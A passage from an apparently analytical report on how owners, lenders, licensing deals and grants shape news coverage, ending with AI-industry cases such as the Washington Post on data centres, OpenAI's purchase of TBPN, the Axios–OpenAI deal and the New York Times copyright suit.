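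The split is weaker evidence than it seems, because very few newspapers defended the giveaway. A dividing line at 10% would have weakened the result for editorials and strengthened the one for columns. The newspapers with little television revenue also included The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, whose editors may be more independent for other reasons. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out newspapers that stayed silent, so it would miss any that did so because of their owners' interests. The Washington Post, whose parent company made 18% of its revenue from television, and the Chicago Tribune, at 37%, published no editorials on the subject in those months.

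Television news offers clearer signs of omission. As far as Snider and Page could tell, no national network reported on the giveaway between mid-1994, when it entered the bill, and the day the Act passed. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post all covered it extensively. The networks replied that the story wasn't newsworthy. Yet NBC's president told a broadcasters' convention that the industry was "in the fight of our lives", and the three networks had mentioned high-definition television, the technology meant to use the airwaves, in 37 stories over the previous four years or so. CNN, a cable channel with little stake in broadcast licences, aired criticism of the giveaway. Local stations ran thousands of announcements asking viewers to oppose charging broadcasters for the airwaves, and news anchors read some of them.

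Snider and Page warn against generalising from a case in which owners had so much to gain.

### Film reviews and company news

Owners have much less to gain from a film review. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2017) studied reviews in outlets owned by News Corp and Time Warner, both of which also owned film studios. Reviewers at News Corp's outlets gave higher ratings to films from its studio, 20th Century Fox, than to films from other studios. That difference doesn't by itself show bias, because the reviewers may simply have liked the kind of films that Fox made.

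To separate taste from bias, the study used individual viewers' online ratings to match Fox's films with other studios' films that appealed to similar tastes. The difference then disappeared. The estimate was precise enough to rule out a bias as large as one extra star, on a four-star scale, for every thirteen films. The study also found no evidence that outlets avoided reviewing their sister studio's weaker films or that particular journalists were biased.

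Bajo, Bigelli and Raimondo (2020), in *Ownership ties, conflict of interest, and the tone of news*, studied Italy, where industrial families and business groups control the major newspapers. They used word counts to measure the tone of about 123,000 articles in the top five newspapers from 2007 to 2011. Newspapers wrote more about companies they had ownership ties to, and used fewer negative and uncertain words about them. The slant was greater when the ownership stake was larger, and smaller at newspapers with better reputations.

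In May 2010, for example, the carmaker Fiat announced that its monthly sales had fallen by 26.6%. La Repubblica put the fall in its headline. La Stampa, which Fiat controlled, led with a surge in Fiat's sales in Britain and Spain, and wrote in the subheading that Germany was dragging the company down.

Bajo and colleagues can't tell whether owners ask for such treatment or journalists provide it to help their careers. Another, more innocent explanation is that journalists at a linked newspaper have better access to the company and know about good news that others miss.

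Ru, Xie and Xue tested that explanation in China in *Common Business Group Affiliation and Media Bias* (2020). Chinese newspaper groups typically keep full ownership of the editorial department but let outside investors buy into the subsidiary that handles printing and advertising. Some of those investors also own shares in listed companies. The researchers could therefore compare a newspaper's reporting on a company before and after the two gained a shared investor, and compare it with reporting by unconnected newspapers of the same type in the same city.

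The newspaper's tone became more positive after the connection formed. An investor might buy shares in a company because it expects good news, which would make later coverage more positive anyway. But the result held when the analysis included only cases in which the investor had bought into the company before it bought into the newspaper.

The tone of connected newspapers followed the company's share price less closely than that of other newspapers, the opposite of what we would expect if they were better informed. The tone of unconnected newspapers also predicted companies' later performance, forced departures of chief executives and penalties from regulators, while the tone of connected newspapers predicted none of these. Connected newspapers were about as likely as others to report bad news, but they sought out more good news and described disappointing earnings more positively. The bias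 was stronger when the company was doing badly.

In one case in the study, Tomorrow Group, an investment company, gave a list of companies it partly owned to a financial newspaper and asked for favourable reports on them. The Chinese press works under state censorship, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other countries. But censorship can't easily explain the difference between connected and unconnected newspapers, because it applies to both.

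### What changes when an outlet is sold

A sale lets researchers compare the same outlet under two owners. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) studied ten American television stations that had their own news programmes and were bought in September 2017 by Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of local stations. Martin and McCrain collected transcripts from 743 stations for June to December of that year, cut them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes, and used software to sort the segments by topic. They then compared the change in coverage at the ten stations after the sale with the change at other stations in the same local markets, a method called difference-in-differences.

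The share of airtime devoted to national politics rose by about three percentage points, a 25% increase over the average, mostly at the expense of local politics. The researchers measured political slant by counting phrases typical of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. By this measure, the acquired stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation of the slant across stations. Before the sale, the acquired stations and the comparison stations had followed similar trends.

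Viewer demand doesn't explain Sinclair's changes to the news. The acquired stations' audiences fell slightly, by too little to distinguish from chance, and the stations that Sinclair already owned had ratings about one percentage point below their local competitors'. Sinclair therefore lost few viewers by changing the news, and it probably saved money by sending the same political segments to many stations. Those savings could explain the turn to national politics but not the move to the right, because a shared segment costs the same whatever its politics.

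These results concern an owner's politics and costs, not its other businesses. *Media Conglomeration, Local News, and Capital Market Consequences* finds that coverage of local companies also fell substantially after Sinclair's acquisitions, but it is hard to see how this served Sinclair's interests. The Wall Street Journal provides more direct evidence of self-interest. *Impact of Media Ownership on News Coverage* reports that after News Corp bought the newspaper in 2007, its tone towards News Corp's competitors turned negative relative to that of The New York Times.

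Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?*, seem to contradict the Sinclair study. They found that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the variation in American newspapers' political slant, and that the owner's identity explained far less. Both results can be true. An owner who wants only to make money from newspapers will give readers what they like, and if most owners are like that, ownership will explain little on average. But that average is a poor guide to how an owner with strong political views or a large business to protect will behave. Ornaghi (2026) studied the three largest American television conglomerates and found that ownership had large effects on stations' coverage of local events and politics, but the direction differed between owners.

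### When an owner has reason to interfere

The findings on film reviews and broadcasting law could differ because owners weigh what they could gain against what they could lose. Free airwaves were worth billions, while one extra star sells few tickets when dozens of other critics have reviewed the film and viewers soon find out whether they like it. DellaVigna and Hermle suggest low returns as one explanation for their result, along with the value of a good reputation and the way conglomerates are organised. The Italian finding that reputable newspapers slanted the news less also suggests reputation matters.

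*Media Mergers and Media Bias with Rational Consumers* (Anderson and McLaren, 2009) shows mathematically why readers can't fully protect themselves by discounting what a newspaper writes about its owner. Even if they know exactly what the owner wants, they don't know what the reporters have found.

Suppose residents think it equally likely that a new data centre, a warehouse full of servers, will or won't raise their electricity bills. The local newspaper has a 60% chance of finding proof of the answer. Its owner builds data centres, so the newspaper prints good news and withholds bad news. It will therefore print nothing whenever bills are going to rise, and also in the 40% of other cases in which it finds no proof. When it prints nothing, residents can work out that the chance of higher bills is

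**1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) = 71%**

Residents would have been certain of higher bills if the newspaper had found proof and printed it. They are right to be suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or has found nothing. If they knew that the newspaper always found the answer, they could infer the bad news from its silence.

Withholding the proof helps the owner only if residents would still accept the data centre at 71%, despite their suspicion. In Anderson and McLaren's model, owners can therefore mislead the public only when their aims are fairly close to what the public already wants. The model covers a single period, so it leaves out any later damage to the newspaper's reputation.

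Competition between outlets helps, because residents who also read a newspaper without the same interest may learn what the first one withheld. It helps much less when every competitor has the same interest. A 2003 preface to Snider and Page's study distinguishes bias in favour of one company from bias in favour of an industry. The television networks were competitors in 1996, but they all wanted the free airwaves, so none had a commercial reason to report what the others left out. Similarly, an outlet owned by one AI developer might readily report a competitor's AI incident but play down the arguments against building more data centres, which both companies need.

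### The Washington Post on data centres

Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post in 2013. He founded Amazon and is its executive chairman and largest shareholder. Amazon's cloud-computing business owns or leases hundreds of data centres and is spending about $60 billion on new ones in four American states. In early 2025, Bezos told the Post's opinion section to focus on "personal liberties and free markets".

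In Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026), Paul Farhi, who reported for the Post for 35 years, examined what that section had published about data centres. He found no editorial or column from the previous six months that opposed building them. Some of the supportive pieces mentioned that Bezos owns the newspaper and founded Amazon, usually near the end, but many did not. Months earlier, in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, Folkenflik (2025) of the public broadcaster NPR had reported on three editorials, published within two weeks, that supported Bezos's or Amazon's interests without disclosing those interests. The table shows examples from both articles.

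| Date | What the Post published | Bezos's or Amazon's interest | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Editorial supporting small nuclear reactors for the military | Amazon has a stake in a developer of small reactors | None |
| 18 October 2025 | Editorial urging faster approval of self-driving cars in Washington | Amazon's self-driving car company had named the city as its next market | None |
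| 25 October 2025 | Editorial defending the new White House ballroom | Amazon helped pay for it | Added the next day, without telling readers of the change |
| May 2026 | Podcast arguing that data centres don't deserve so much hate | Amazon's data centres | None |
| 28 May 2026 | Guest column calling data centres essential to American military power | Amazon's data centres | None |
| 8 June 2026 | Editorial criticising politicians who oppose new data centres | Amazon's data centres | None |

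The Post added the line about the ballroom only after Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia University, asked about it. Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the editorial page, told Folkenflik that in her time "we never knowingly failed to disclose" such conflicts. She resigned in 2025 over the changes to the section.

The Post also has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which pays to show the newspaper's articles in ChatGPT. Farhi found hardly any mention of the deal in opinion columns about data centres or AI, even when a column was about ChatGPT. OpenAI has committed $138 billion to Amazon's cloud business over several years, so Bezos has reason to want OpenAI to do well. Farhi found no mention of that agreement in the Post's supportive commentary.

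A spokesperson for the Post, Olivia Petersen, declined to discuss particular articles. She said that the newspaper tries to tell readers who its owner is when an editorial mentions Amazon or its founder "in a meaningful way", and that the Post's website explains Bezos's ownership and its disclosure policy. Under the policy as Petersen described it, an editorial could help Amazon by arguing for more data centres and need no disclosure, as long as it didn't mention the company or its founder.

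Farhi's evidence on disclosure is good, because anyone can open an article and see whether the disclosure is there. His evidence on opinion is harder to interpret, because he doesn't say how many pieces he read. If one in five pieces on a comparable opinion page opposed data centres, and each piece were an independent draw, the chance of finding no opposition would be 33% in five pieces but about 1% in twenty.

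Even a long run of Post opinion pieces supporting data centres wouldn't show that Amazon's profits were the reason. An opinion page devoted to free markets would probably support data centres whoever owned it. Bezos shaped the section by choosing that focus, but he may have done so out of conviction. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare the Post with free-market opinion pages whose owners have no data centres. The person judging each piece's position would also have to be unaware of which newspaper published it.

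The Post's news pages have been more sceptical. Farhi found articles on data centres' demand for electricity and water, their noise and pollution, and the people who live near them. On 7 June 2026 the print edition ran a front-page story about residents near Columbus, Ohio, who were fighting an Amazon data centre. The story disclosed Bezos's interest, as the paper's news articles generally did. Bezos's ownership hasn't kept criticism of Amazon's data centres off the front page, but Farhi's review can't show whether the news pages would have been tougher, or would have run other stories, under a different owner.

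Readers can punish an owner whose interference they notice. More than 300,000 digital subscribers cancelled after Bezos blocked the Post's 2024 endorsement of Kamala Harris, and another 75,000 left after he changed the opinion section. Sinclair's viewers hardly reacted, perhaps because few knew their station had a new owner. Readers can also easily overlook a missing disclosure about Amazon at the bottom of an editorial.

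### OpenAI's talk show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show about technology and business that runs for three hours every weekday. TBPN has a staff of 11 and draws about 70,000 viewers an episode across all platforms, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026). The audience is small but includes many founders, investors and executives. OpenAI didn't disclose the price.

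In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would run its own programming, choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said that the purchase agreement explicitly protects this. In the same announcement, OpenAI placed the show in its strategy department under Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer and a former political strategist in the Clinton administration. It also said that the hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, would help OpenAI with communications and marketing outside the show.

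The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* (2026) argues that these promises contradict each other, because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff at any time. OpenAI could keep both promises by never interfering in an episode, but the hosts know that OpenAI controls their jobs and budget, and they will find it awkward to criticise a product launch they helped to plan.

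Coogan answered that the show is live. "We don't need to run anything through anyone," he said, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). A live broadcast makes it hard for OpenAI to cut a remark in advance, but it gives less protection against subjects being left out, because the hosts choose most of their subjects and guests before they go on air. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on the company.

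The sale also changed who pays for the show. TBPN made about $5 million from advertising in 2025. Its target for 2026 was $15 million according to Axios and over $30 million according to The Next Web, both citing The Wall Street Journal. Its sponsors included Google's Gemini, a direct competitor of ChatGPT. OpenAI is winding the advertising business down, which frees the hosts from pressure by sponsors but leaves OpenAI as their only source of money. The show will no longer lose advertising revenue if viewers leave, but OpenAI still has a reason to leave the hosts alone, since the show is of little use to it if the audience stops trusting them.

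TBPN's coverage could become more favourable to OpenAI even if no one at OpenAI interferes. The show's guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Axios questions whether OpenAI's competitors will still agree to interviews. If they decline, viewers will hear more from OpenAI's partners and investors.

Researchers could measure how the show's guest lists and treatment of OpenAI changed after April 2026 and compare those changes with changes at similar shows that nobody bought. But the earlier episodes wouldn't be a clean baseline, because Altman had invested in Coogan's first company in 2013 and the two had known each other since. If that relationship had already softened the show's treatment of OpenAI, the comparison would capture only the additional effect of the purchase.

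## Do licensing fees, grants and loans affect coverage?

An AI developer that licenses a publisher's articles can't replace the editor, as an owner can, or cancel next month's order, as an advertiser can. It has usually promised to pay for several years, whatever the publisher prints. A licensing deal should therefore put only weak pressure on coverage, but it may still have some effect, since bank loans also last for years and newspapers seem to favour the banks that lend to them.

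### How a licence differs from advertising

If licensing fees soften coverage, the effect should be strongest while the publisher and the AI developer are negotiating a contract and weakest in the years between negotiations. A carmaker that dislikes an article about its brakes can stop advertising within weeks, but OpenAI has agreed to pay News Corp until about May 2029 and would have to break the contract to stop sooner. An unwelcome article therefore mainly puts the next contract at risk. OpenAI's negotiators may have forgotten a 2025 investigation by the time they discuss renewal, but they will remember one published during the talks. Pay-by-use contracts are an exception, because the publisher's income can fall at any time.

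The parent company usually signs the deal, which puts some distance between the money and the newsroom. A reporter at the New York Post doesn't sell licences and may never meet anyone from OpenAI, whereas a small newspaper's staff may well know the local car dealer who advertises in it.

Other features of licensing should increase its influence. Only a handful of AI developers pay large sums for news, so a publisher can't easily replace one that leaves, whereas a newspaper that loses Toyota's advertising can offer the space to Ford. Licence fees are nearly all profit, and they are steady, like the advertising that did most to reduce coverage of car recalls. Readers can see who advertises but can't read a confidential contract, so an outlet that softens a story runs less risk of embarrassment.

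### Newspapers and the banks that lend to them

A bank loan also lasts for years, has private terms, and leaves the borrower most exposed at renewal. In *Media Capture by Banks*, Durante, Fabiani and colleagues (2025) used a company database to identify the main banks of 20 leading newspapers in France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They looked at how the newspapers covered the quarterly results of 30 listed banks between 2013 and 2018. Listed banks must publish results every quarter, so the researchers had a full list of events, including those a newspaper ignored.

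A newspaper may write more about the banks that lend to it without being biased, because those banks are mostly domestic and readers care more about domestic banks than foreign ones. The researchers therefore tested whether newspapers treated good and bad news differently. The table covers newspapers and banks from the same country, and counts an announcement as covered if the newspaper published at least one article about that bank alone.

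| | Profits covered | Losses covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that lend to the newspaper | 58% | 42% | +16 points |
| Other banks | 38% | 46% | −8 points |

Newspapers covered other banks' losses more often than their profits, probably because losses are rarer and so make bigger news, but they covered their own lenders' profits more often than those lenders' losses. The gap between the two rows is 24 percentage points.

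The main estimate removes other possible explanations. In simplified form, it is

**coverage = β × (lender × profit) + newspaper–bank baseline + bank–quarter effect + newspaper–country–quarter effect + controls + error**

The baseline controls for a newspaper's permanent interest in a particular bank. The bank–quarter effect controls for anything that made a bank newsworthy to everyone that quarter, and the last effect controls for a newspaper's passing interest in, say, Spanish banks. β is the extra chance that a newspaper covers its lender's profits, compared with the lender's losses and with other banks. The estimate is 19 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 8 to 30. The researchers also assigned newspapers fictitious lenders at random, 10,000 times. The fictitious loans had no effect on average, and nearly all of the estimates for them were far smaller than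 the estimate for the real loans.

Most of the gap in the table comes from extra coverage of lenders' profits. The difference in coverage of losses, 42% against 46%, could be due to chance. So newspapers clearly promoted their lenders, but the evidence that they hid their lenders' losses is weaker. The finance magazines that recommended advertisers' funds showed a similar pattern.

Evidence of omission is stronger for weaker banks, which had more to fear from bad press. At general-interest newspapers, coverage of a lender's losses fell by 16 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the bank's capital, its cushion against losses, was lower. When a weak bank announced a loss, heavier press coverage went with a share price up to 3% lower within three days, relative to stronger banks. But banks announced losses in only about 12% of cases, so this result rests on few events.

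Newspapers also seem to have made their lenders' losses less prominent. They were more likely to report a lender's losses in an article that also discussed other companies, and its profits in a separate article. Relative to other banks, the share of stand-alone articles was 20 percentage points higher for lenders' profits than for their losses.

The effect on whether a newspaper covered the results at all was 21 points for general-interest newspapers and 13 points for financial ones, but the 13-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A financial newspaper can hardly skip a large bank's results, just as a technology site can hardly skip a new model from OpenAI. Durante and colleagues think financial newspapers favour their lenders with longer articles instead, but that estimate isn't statistically significant either.

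A study of 119 bank mergers and acquisitions found that newspapers were no more or less likely to cover a deal when their lender was the buyer, but their coverage was more favorable. They were 7 percentage points less likely to mention negative consequences. Their tone was also more positive by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, a difference on the edge of what chance could produce. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT to rate 7,565 articles and checked a sample against two human readers.

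Loans may also affect coverage of policies that matter to the lenders' whole industry. During the eurozone debt crisis of 2011 and 2012, banks that held more Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt had more to lose if those governments didn't repay in full. A newspaper whose lenders' holdings of this debt were one standard deviation higher was 14 percentage points less likely to publish an article that blamed banks for the crisis, compared with an average of 48%. It was also about 12 points less likely to publish one in favour of restructuring the debt, compared with an average of 39%, though that estimate is less certain. These figures compare different newspapers, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

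Loans to a newspaper's parent company had no significant effect on the newspaper's coverage. If the same is true of licensing, a contract that News Corp signs for the whole group will influence its newsrooms less than one that a newsroom's own managers sign. The comparison is imperfect because a licence sells the newsroom's own articles, and the newsroom may receive some of the money.

A newspaper with heavy debts can also go bankrupt if its bank refuses to renew a loan, while News Corp would lose less than 1% of its revenue if OpenAI ended their deal. In the study, newspapers with very little long-term debt showed no sign of favouring their lenders. A typical licence at a large publisher therefore probably has a much smaller effect than the 19 points found in the study. The effect may be closer to 19 points at a small outlet that couldn't survive without one developer's money.

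### Grants from foundations

A grant is usually easier to stop than a licence, and the donor often pays for a particular kind of work. Researchers have mostly studied grants through interviews. *Foundation funding and the boundaries of journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) draws on 74 interviews conducted in 2017 with staff at ten foundations, 13 non-profit outlets that cover international affairs and nine organisations that pass on foundations' money.

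The foundations said they worked hard to avoid influencing individual stories. This was in many foundations' own interest, because they wanted to draw attention to causes such as global health, and readers are more likely to believe an article if they trust that nobody paid for its conclusions.

Foundations' money still influenced which subjects got covered. Most foundations funded specific themes and seldom paid general running costs, so outlets had to find subjects that interested both sides, and these talks could last up to three years. Human trafficking, land rights and global health attracted the most support, while human rights, humanitarian aid and press freedom attracted less. Outlets also had to show funders evidence of their work's effects, which encouraged them to publish long explanatory pieces instead of breaking news. Two outlets closed, and their managers thought their own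 dislike of fundraising was part of the reason.

*The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019) reports similar findings from interviews with seven foundation employees and 37 journalists at 30 American non-profit newsrooms. All but one of the journalists mentioned grants that required them to use a new technology, such as virtual reality or a tool for collecting readers' questions. Many doubted that the technology improved their stories. One said that when a funder paid for something, the newsroom "did it no matter what." Journalists also had to promote the projects at conferences and in trade magazines, which one described as doing public relations for the foundation.

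OpenAI's grants also come with technology. OpenAI (2025) described how newspapers with Lenfest fellowships experiment with its software, and how a training programme for newsrooms outside the United States ends with participants building AI prototypes. Participants don't have to praise OpenAI in their articles, but an editor who spends a month supervising a chatbot project has less time to supervise investigations, including those of AI companies.

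Such grants could also affect reporting on what AI can do. Foundation employees told Ferrucci and Nelson that newsrooms were generally less willing to report failed experiments than successful ones, because they feared losing future funding. A newsroom that tests ChatGPT at OpenAI's expense has the same reason to describe the test as a success, and its reporters may hear more about the tool's uses than its mistakes.

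Neither study compared articles from funded newsrooms with articles from other newsrooms, so neither measured how much the coverage changed. Interviews can understate influence because people often don't notice it in themselves or don't want to admit it. For example, editors at three finance magazines denied that advertisers influenced them, but their lists of recommended funds suggested otherwise. Interviews can also overstate influence if staff blame a funder for changes that their managers wanted anyway. Lincoln (2025) reviewed studies of journalism philanthropy and found the research limited.

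### Google's and Facebook's money

Google and Facebook ran the largest earlier funding programmes by technology companies. *Funding Intermediaries* (Papaevangelou, 2024) identified 6,773 organisations that took part in them between 2017 and early 2022. *Journalism, Platforms, and the Challenges of Public Policy*, also by Papaevangelou, counted 45 intermediaries, from universities to journalism associations, that handed out the money, reviewed applications or ran their own projects. OpenAI now uses the American Journalism Project and Lenfest in much the same way.

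The timing of the companies' funding suggests that they wanted to influence policy. In 2013, when the French government was considering a tax on Google to compensate the press, Google set up a €60 million fund for French publishers. It later extended the model to the rest of Europe and then worldwide. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Media Takeover* found that Google's spending on the media followed threats of regulation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2018 that people in the industry, including some recipients, saw such donations as guilt money from companies that had taken most of the advertising revenue.

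A company can give money to improve its reputation without getting better coverage in return. Papaevangelou argues that funding from Google and Facebook guarantees neither favourable coverage nor escape from regulation. That is plausible, since governments kept regulating both companies, but his data cover who got money, not what they published. Agarwal, who interviewed publishers in India, concluded that Google's programmes made its relationship with publishers even more unequal. This helps explain why publishers might feel pressure, but doesn't measure how they responded to it.

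A small Canadian study did look at articles. A 2023 law required large platforms to pay for news, and Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. In an article republished by the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, political scientist Dave Snow examined 48 items about the law or the deal from three national newspapers and the public broadcaster CBC. Among items published in the month after the deal, he found the 25 news stories largely even-handed, but five of the six opinion pieces supported making platforms pay. The three opinion pieces in the Toronto Star complained that Google was paying too little.

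In June 2024, Google chose a group of small independent outlets, rather than a consortium of large publishers, to distribute the money. The National Post, whose owner belonged to the consortium, then published four news stories and three opinion pieces about the decision. All three opinion pieces criticised Google's choice, and the news stories mostly quoted critics. The Toronto Star's owner also had an interest in the money, but the paper published no opinion pieces raising such concerns that summer.

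Google got little praise for its money. The law required it to pay, so newspapers could attack Google without much risk to their income, and they stood to gain by demanding more money or more control over it. The Post seems to have followed its financial interests, but its conservatism and its dislike of the new group's politics could also explain its hostility. Snow is a critic of media subsidies, apparently did the classification himself, and did not compare these outlets with any that had no stake in the money. His study is better evidence that opinion pages can follow a publisher's interests than that payments buy favourable coverage.

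### Axios and OpenAI

The best-documented deal between a newsroom and an AI developer is between Axios, an American publisher of short newsletters, and OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville for three years. Nieman Lab, a website about the news industry, described this as the first time OpenAI had directly funded newsrooms. The two companies added nine more newsletters in 2026, bringing the total to 13, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026).

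OpenAI pays the cost of starting the newsletters, including staff, and gives Axios free credits for OpenAI's business software. In return, OpenAI can train its models on Axios's free articles, and ChatGPT can summarise and link to Axios stories in its answers. The deal is partly a licence and partly something like a grant. Axios chose the first four cities itself.

Neither Axios nor OpenAI will disclose how much OpenAI is paying, though Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, told Nieman Lab that the amount was "significant". Axios advertises local jobs at $65,000 to $125,000 a year, so if OpenAI's money pays for 20 reporters, their salaries would total $1.3 million to $2.5 million a year, not counting editors and technology. That would be modest for a company that Cox reportedly valued at $525 million, but the new newsletters might not exist without the money.

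VandeHei said in 2025 that nothing Axios did depended on OpenAI, and that the four newsrooms would continue if the funding ended. He expected a newsroom to take about three years to become profitable or nearly so. In August 2026 he told CJR that it would be "a great success" if each city made a profit within five years, and Axios Local as a whole was still losing money. If the slower timetable is right, OpenAI's three-year funding will end while the newsrooms are still losing money. Axios will then have to cover the losses itself, find another funder or ask OpenAI to renew, which gives its managers more reason to please OpenAI as the deal nears its end.

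Axios's contract with OpenAI doesn't mention an editorial firewall, a rule that would stop the people who handle the money from influencing the journalism. VandeHei said that both sides took Axios's independence for granted: "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write." The contract gives OpenAI no stated right to interfere, but an Axios reporter would have no clause to cite if someone did. OpenAI did include editorial protections in its later agreement to buy the talk show TBPN.

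The companies also won't say whether the contract prevents Axios from suing OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson told CJR that these terms are confidential. Readers may not know the deal exists, because Axios doesn't mention it in most of its OpenAI coverage unless the story is about media deals. Its local job advertisements don't mention it either.

There is little evidence of staff unease. One anonymous employee told CJR that the lack of transparency had contributed to some unease among reporters. Holly Moore, the executive editor of Axios Local, acknowledged early questions about whether OpenAI should train on their stories, but said people relaxed once they learned they didn't have to use AI in their reporting. Neither described anyone softening a story. But Axios has no union, and it cut a tenth of its staff in the months before the deal and another 11 jobs in 2026, so its reporters may not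 want to complain in public.

Axios has continued to publish damaging news about OpenAI, including allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides and coverage of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. Reporters in cities where OpenAI helps fund local coverage have written about fights over data centres. Axios is therefore very unlikely to have a general ban on bad news about OpenAI.

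Axios's coverage of the suicides and the Musk case doesn't rule out smaller effects. Many other outlets covered them too, so a better test would be Axios's exclusives, or the headlines and length of its stories. CJR didn't compare Axios's articles about OpenAI with those of other outlets, or with Axios's own articles from before the deal.

Axios's enthusiasm for AI makes such a comparison harder. VandeHei uses Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and has said that AI is a better editor and writer than anyone at his company. If Axios wrote favourably about OpenAI, its managers' opinions of AI could explain both the articles and the deal. Axios expects to have newsletters in 43 cities by the end of 2026, about 30 of them without start-up money from OpenAI. It would help to check whether the newsletters OpenAI funds cover data centres or local uses of AI differently from the others.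 This would miss any influence on Axios as a whole, since every newsletter belongs to the company that signed the contract.

### Public relations or an ordinary sale?

Tofel and VandeHei disagree about what newsrooms are selling when they take OpenAI's money. Tofel thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards its spending on news as marketing and public relations. He expects it to help sell OpenAI's products and perhaps to weaken support for regulation and taxes that he considers urgent. He doesn't want newsrooms to refuse the money, but he wants those that take it to put a matching effort into investigating AI companies and to point out when colleagues compromise.

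There is good evidence for the public relations part of Tofel's argument. The Axios proposal won over Chris Lehane, the former political strategist who also oversees TBPN for OpenAI. VandeHei explained OpenAI's interest by saying "They need some wins." In March 2026 he said on a panel hosted by OpenAI that "AI will save local news". OpenAI can benefit from a statement like that even if reporters don't change their coverage, so a payment made for public relations doesn't necessarily bias the news.

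Tofel also argues that larger sums make it more tempting to hold back. The research on advertising and loans mostly supports him, if size is measured relative to the outlet's finances. Magazines that earned a bigger share of their advertising revenue from cigarettes wrote less about smoking, and newspapers with little long-term debt showed no sign of favouring their lenders. By that standard, a $250 million contract may tempt News Corp less than funding for one salary would tempt a struggling local newsroom.

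VandeHei describes the deal as a financial transaction in which OpenAI wants content and Axios names a price, accepting if it is fair. He is right that OpenAI gets something useful. OpenAI says Americans asked ChatGPT for local news a million times a week as of February 2026. ChatGPT can't supply that news unless someone reports it. But advertising is also an ordinary sale, and advertisers have influenced coverage while paying no more than the going rate.

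The financial pressure on Axios depends on how much it would lose if OpenAI left. If OpenAI paid $2 million a year and another developer would pay $1.8 million for the same articles, offending OpenAI would put only $200,000 a year at risk, and VandeHei's description would be close to the truth. If nobody else would pay, the whole $2 million would be at risk. VandeHei talked to several AI companies from late 2023, but there is no public sign that any of the others offered to pay for newsrooms. Axios also gives most of its articles away, which weakens its position as a seller.

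VandeHei leaves it to readers to decide whether Axios favours OpenAI or any other sponsor. "The market will set the relationship," he told CJR. But readers can judge this only from what Axios publishes, and only if they know about the deal.

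## Could newsrooms' finances push coverage against AI developers?

Some news outlets stand to gain when an AI developer does badly. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for damages, news sites are losing readers to AI answers, and philanthropists who worry about AI pay the salaries of some of the reporters who cover it. If OpenAI's payments are a reason to check whether News Corp goes easy on the company, these interests are a reason to check whether other outlets are too hard on it.

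### Copyright lawsuits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on millions of its articles without permission. OpenAI is relying on fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying of protected work. The Times and the other news publishers in the case are claiming damages over 10.8 million works, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At the start of November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on requests for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

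The Trump administration sided with OpenAI in the Times' copyright lawsuit in September, according to The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). The Times, however, can cite an internal message in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", as quoted in Abu-Fadel's *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (2026). That matters because copying is less likely to be fair use if it replaces the original in the market. The publishers have also asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools that could search its training data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

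The plaintiffs could win far more than any licence fee would pay them. Even $100 a work would total $1.08 billion across all the plaintiffs. OpenAI accuses the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday".

A large claim for damages doesn't necessarily give editors a reason to be harsh, because a single article can hardly affect the verdict. Suppose the Times's share of the damages would be $500 million. A slanted story that raised its chance of winning by one in a million would be worth $500, too little to justify risking the newspaper's reputation. Years of hostile coverage might be worth more if they made OpenAI more willing to settle or lawmakers more willing to protect publishers.

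Resentment seems more likely than financial calculation to bias coverage. Reporters may believe that OpenAI took their work, and their employer tells them so. According to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*, Sulzberger told an industry congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in response to abuses by AI companies. He was talking about how publishers should fight AI platforms, not how reporters should cover them. But Times reporters know his views, just as News Corp editors know about their company's licensing deals.

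Partiality is easiest to see when a publisher reports on its own lawsuit. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court revived a suit by Raw Story, a progressive American news site, which accuses OpenAI of removing authors' names and other copyright information from thousands of articles. Raw Story (2026) called the ruling a "major legal victory" and quoted its publisher and its founder at length. It also explained that the court had allowed Raw Story to amend its complaint and continue, without deciding whether the claim was right. Readers of that article know that Raw Story is reporting on its own case, but they are less likely to think of the lawsuit when the site covers an AI incident at OpenAI.

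### Suing one company and selling to another

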